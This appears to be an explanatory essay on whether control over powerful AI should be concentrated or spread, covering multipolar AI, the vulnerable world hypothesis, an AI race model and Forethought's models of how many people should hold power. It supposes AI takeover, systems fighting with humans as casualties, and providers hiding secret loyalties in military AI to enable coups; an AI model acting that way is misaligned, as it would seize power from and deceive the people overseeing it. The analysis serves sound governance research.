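Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people would probably be safer with many powerful AI systems than with one. In their example, each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, so a single dominant system would give people a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a large population of systems, about a tenth would share those values, and people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

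How much spreading power more widely helps depends on how many allies people need. Suppose there are 100 systems, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned.

| Aligned systems that people need | Chance of having enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 98% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 15 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.2% |

The 100 systems are safer than one if people need up to 14 allies, but less safe if they need 15 or more. The chances are also unlikely to be independent. If all 100 developers used the same training method, and it worked either for all of them or for none, people would again have a 10% chance.

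Many systems could also fight one another for a long time, with people as civilian casualties. If a multipolar world gave people a 40% chance without persistent conflict and no chance with it, a single system that gave them a 10% chance would be better only if persistent conflict were more than 75% likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the multipolar world, but they don't conclude that more companies should build such systems. More projects would make it harder for humanity to decide against building the systems, and harder to detect and disable dangerous ones.

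*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay connected with the Foresight Institute's grants programme, lists several dangers of concentrating control in one organisation. Competition for the top job would favour ruthless people, and fewer outsiders would test the organisation's systems for deception. Rivals with nuclear weapons might also attack if they thought somebody was about to take over the world. This last danger seems especially serious because they might attack even if the takeover would have failed or nobody was attempting one.

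People may not get to choose between a world with one dominant AI and a world with many competing agents. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) thinks many competing agents are more likely, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to scale up and the leading competitors are closely matched. He adds that a single dominant AI would have to be aligned perfectly on the first attempt.

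### Abilities that may be too dangerous to spread

The strongest argument for limiting the spread of power concerns destructive technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial and some mixed, but the urn might contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

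Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Nobody knew in advance that making them would be this difficult.

According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three features:

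- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are illegal and almost universally condemned.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls the people in the last group the *apocalyptic residual*, and thinks it plausible that they are more than one in a million. At exactly one in a million, a weapon available to 1,000 random people has a 0.1% chance of reaching at least one such person. If a million people can get it, the chance is 63%. If everyone can, about 8,000 people would be willing to use it. Threatening to punish them wouldn't help. Majority rule wouldn't either, since they are a tiny minority.

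To stop plotters from destroying cities, states would need extremely effective *preventive policing*. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device that streams video and sound to AI systems, which alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. He also suggests that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean jailing 800,000 innocent people.

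Domestic surveillance doesn't stop one state from attacking another. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, countries would need global governance strong enough to ban it and inspect every country. The hypothesis therefore gives a reason to concentrate authority both over individuals within states and over the states themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident it is false. He says little about the disadvantages of his remedies because he considers them well known, though he warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, a worry similar to Caplan's. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and points to the downsides of relying too heavily on governance.

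Societies can reduce some of the risk without a world government or universal surveillance. For example, Bostrom suggests a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories don't need their own DNA synthesis machines. This would concentrate one dangerous ability and leave wealth, votes and most other technology as widely spread as before. It would not help against a weapon made from things everybody already has.

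### When more competitors mean less safety

Competition can also make careful developers take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

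A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it faces an extra ε chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

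s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. When μ and e are both 1, teams choose a safety level of 50% if there are two of them and 20% if there are five, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

The table shows the risk calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with an enmity of 1. A higher μ means skill matters more compared with cutting corners.

| μ | What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
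|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | Its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| 4 | Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | Its own capability | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | Everyone's capability | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception in the table is when μ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

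When every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 20%, and one that is at least 1 ahead takes no risks. Equal ability is therefore dangerous in this model, because the leader takes more risks when the second team is close behind.

But "safe" here means only that the winner avoids an accident. With an enmity of 1, the losing teams consider the winner's success as bad as a disaster, and they might be right if the winner used its AI to rule them. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the research organisation Forethought argues that a country with a large lead could slow AI development at the most dangerous moment, but could also end up with far too much power. Forethought therefore prefers that several companies share power within the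 leading country, or that several democracies lead together.

Developers can also reduce the danger by sharing the benefits of winning. A guarantee that the losers will share in the winner's wealth would probably reduce enmity between teams, if they believed it. In the example with five teams, a μ of 1 and no information, halving the enmity lowers the risk from 80% to 60%. Merging the five teams into two lowers it to 50%, and doing both removes it. Spreading the benefits of AI more widely can therefore make its development safer, even though spreading the race across more teams can make it more dangerous.

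Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI determines the whole outcome and that no outsider makes the teams behave safely. Both assumptions make competition look worse. If a government could enforce a minimum level of safety, a race among five teams might be no more dangerous than a race between two.

### How many people should share control

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) roughly estimates how many people should hold power if the aim is a future close to the best possible one. Its main model, which it credits to the philosopher Will MacAskill, divides powerful people into three types. *Bodhisattvas* have the best values and want to fill the universe with flourishing beings. *Rivals* also want vast resources but would use them for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. *Easygoers* care mostly about what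 happens nearby.

An auction divides up the resources of space. The easygoers spend their money on the Milky Way and its surroundings, so bodhisattvas and rivals can buy distant galaxies cheaply. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the fraction of the possible value that the future achieves is

B ÷ (B + R)

If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the expected value with N holders of power is

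½ × [1 − (1 − 0.0002)^N]

The part in square brackets is the chance of having at least one bodhisattva or rival. The half is there because both types are equally common.

*The value of moral diversity* assumes that bodhisattvas and rivals have equal resources on average. If rivals are ten times as effective with the same resources, value becomes B/(B + 10R), and the expected value with a very large number of holders falls from 50% to 1/11, or about 9%. In the last column, the two groups are equally effective again, but some holders are *destroyers*, people who would ruin everything if they could. This column assumes that one holder in a million is a destroyer and that a single destroyer reduces the value to zero.

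| Holders of power | Equally effective | Rivals ten times as effective | Equally effective, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 27% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 9% | 18% |

With 1,000 holders, the rivals' greater ability hardly matters, because the few bodhisattvas usually have no rivals. With 10,000 holders, there is a 23% chance that there is at least one bodhisattva and no rivals, which accounts for most of the 27%. With a million holders, there are almost certainly plenty of both types, and the rivals get most of the galaxies because they are more effective. Adding holders then makes the expected outcome worse, even without destroyers.

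If bodhisattvas were ten times as effective instead, the limit would be 91%. But they might well be the weaker side, because they care about other beings and some rivals don't, a handicap discussed in the previous section. Giving both sides equally capable AI could bring the limit back towards 50%, which redistributing money alone might not do. A very able easygoer would do little harm, though, because it doesn't want the distant galaxies. The effective number of holders can be misleading here because it counts everyone's influence in the same way.

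Forethought estimates that between one in a million and one in four people would be bodhisattvas. If rivals are about as rare as bodhisattvas, spreading power to more people helps until roughly 100,000 to a million people hold it. If rivals are much more common, the gains stop at a smaller number. If more than a tenth of powerful people are rivals, a few bodhisattvas achieve very little.

More holders may still help in that case, because people with conflicting goals can all contribute to something they each value a little. Suppose everyone values a unit of some shared good at one thousandth of a unit of their own favourite project. If 500 people each contribute one unit, each gives up 1 and gets back 0.5, but if 2,000 people contribute, each gets back 2. An agreement is worthwhile when the number of people exceeds 1 divided by the relative value they place on the shared good. *The value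 of moral diversity* assumes that this value lies between one millionth and one, and is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between them. On this assumption, an agreement is worthwhile about a third of the time with 100 holders, two thirds with 10,000 and always with a million.

More people could also make narrower deals attractive. In the essay's example, ten people from different nations all fund a good that each values at 0.11, because their combined contributions are worth 1.1 to each of them. When there are two people from each nation, in the essay, they switch to funding national glory, which they value at 0.8. But each person would get 1.6 from the deal within their nation and 2.2 from a deal among all 20, so the example works only if the wider agreement is harder to reach or enforce.

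Powerful people may also think more carefully about their values when others can challenge them. A lone dictator might be surrounded by people and AI systems that agree with everything they say. Most of this benefit probably comes from increasing the number of people who hold power from one to between 10 and 100, though rare moral insights could make it worth spreading power among up to about 10,000.

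Together, these considerations suggest 10,000 to a million holders of power. The risk from destroyers is a reason to favour the lower end. The essay guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers, and concludes that having more than about 10,000 holders would then reduce the expected value. It gives this risk less weight than the benefits because it doubts that one person could destroy so much.

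The essay says these figures depend heavily on guesses and that the best number is probably higher, for several reasons. The model leaves out fairness and the possibility that people who seize power are worse than average. It also assumes that, under the best values, more resources are always better in direct proportion, with no diminishing returns. Finally, it assumes that powerful people differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen humans do. Ten colleagues who staged a coup together would be much more alike, and might have little more moral diversity than one person.

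Perhaps the model's most useful result is that spreading power from 10 holders to 10,000 brings much larger gains than spreading it from a million to eight billion. Forethought therefore considers it especially important to prevent AI-enabled coups by small groups, even compared with preventing a rise in wealth inequality.

### What different policies spread

People who agree that power should be spread more widely may support policies with quite different effects.

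| What the policy spreads | Example | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | A share of AI profits for everyone | Makes losing a race less costly | Differences in ability |
| Votes | A multilateral AI project | Lets a majority overrule a leader | Persuasion and slow decisions |
| Access to AI models | Capable AI advisers for all citizens | Narrows differences in ability | Dangerous uses and dependence on suppliers |
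| Defensive technology | Software that contains break-ins | Protects people without their having to agree | Attacks that nobody can stop |
| Vetoes | International approval for claiming space resources | Prevents irreversible moves by one party | Deadlock |

Votes and model access can support each other. Forethought suggests giving citizens superintelligent advisers to help them keep power democratic once they have less economic bargaining power. In the illustration with 1,000 agents, the able agent has only one vote, but it could write the proposals and persuade the voters. Good advisers would make that harder, unless the able agent supplies them.

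A company that offers an AI model only through its own servers can block dangerous requests, but it can also cut people off. If it publishes the model's weights, it can do neither. With open-weight models only months behind the leading models, governments may have little time to decide which abilities are safe to spread.

Forethought also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several providers. Suppose each of three providers independently has a 20% chance of hiding a secret loyalty in its systems. The chance that a coup can go ahead is 0.8% if it needs all three, but 49% if any one is enough, compared with 20% for a single provider. Dividing up military AI is therefore safer only if each part can stop the others, or at least can't seize power alone.

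Defensive technology avoids much of this problem because one person's protection rarely threatens another. Buterin wants technology to make the world less like open steppes, where people must conquer or be conquered, and more like land with mountains and rivers, where better government is easier. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, mathematically proven to keep the parts of a system separate. Each part can reach only the data it has explicit permission to use, so an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically get the rest. Vehicles and other autonomous systems built this way would be harder to take over, but seL4 offers no protection against a nuclear bomb or a new disease.

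Vetoes give more people the power to block proposals, but not to carry them out. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of blocking a good proposal, it passes 95% of the time with five holders, 37% with 100 and almost never with 1,000. Vetoes are best suited to rare decisions that would be very hard to reverse, which may include claiming resources in space. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow everyone else without fighting.

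Deadlock is less dangerous if the rules are set to expire. The countries that founded Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

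An expiry date also changes whom a veto helps. Under a permanent rule, each veto protects whoever benefits from the rule. If the rule lapses after 20 years unless everyone renews it, a single veto can end it. That is useful when the rule turns out to be a mistake, but an agent that wanted to claim the nearest stars could also wait until a ban on claiming them came up for renewal, then veto it.
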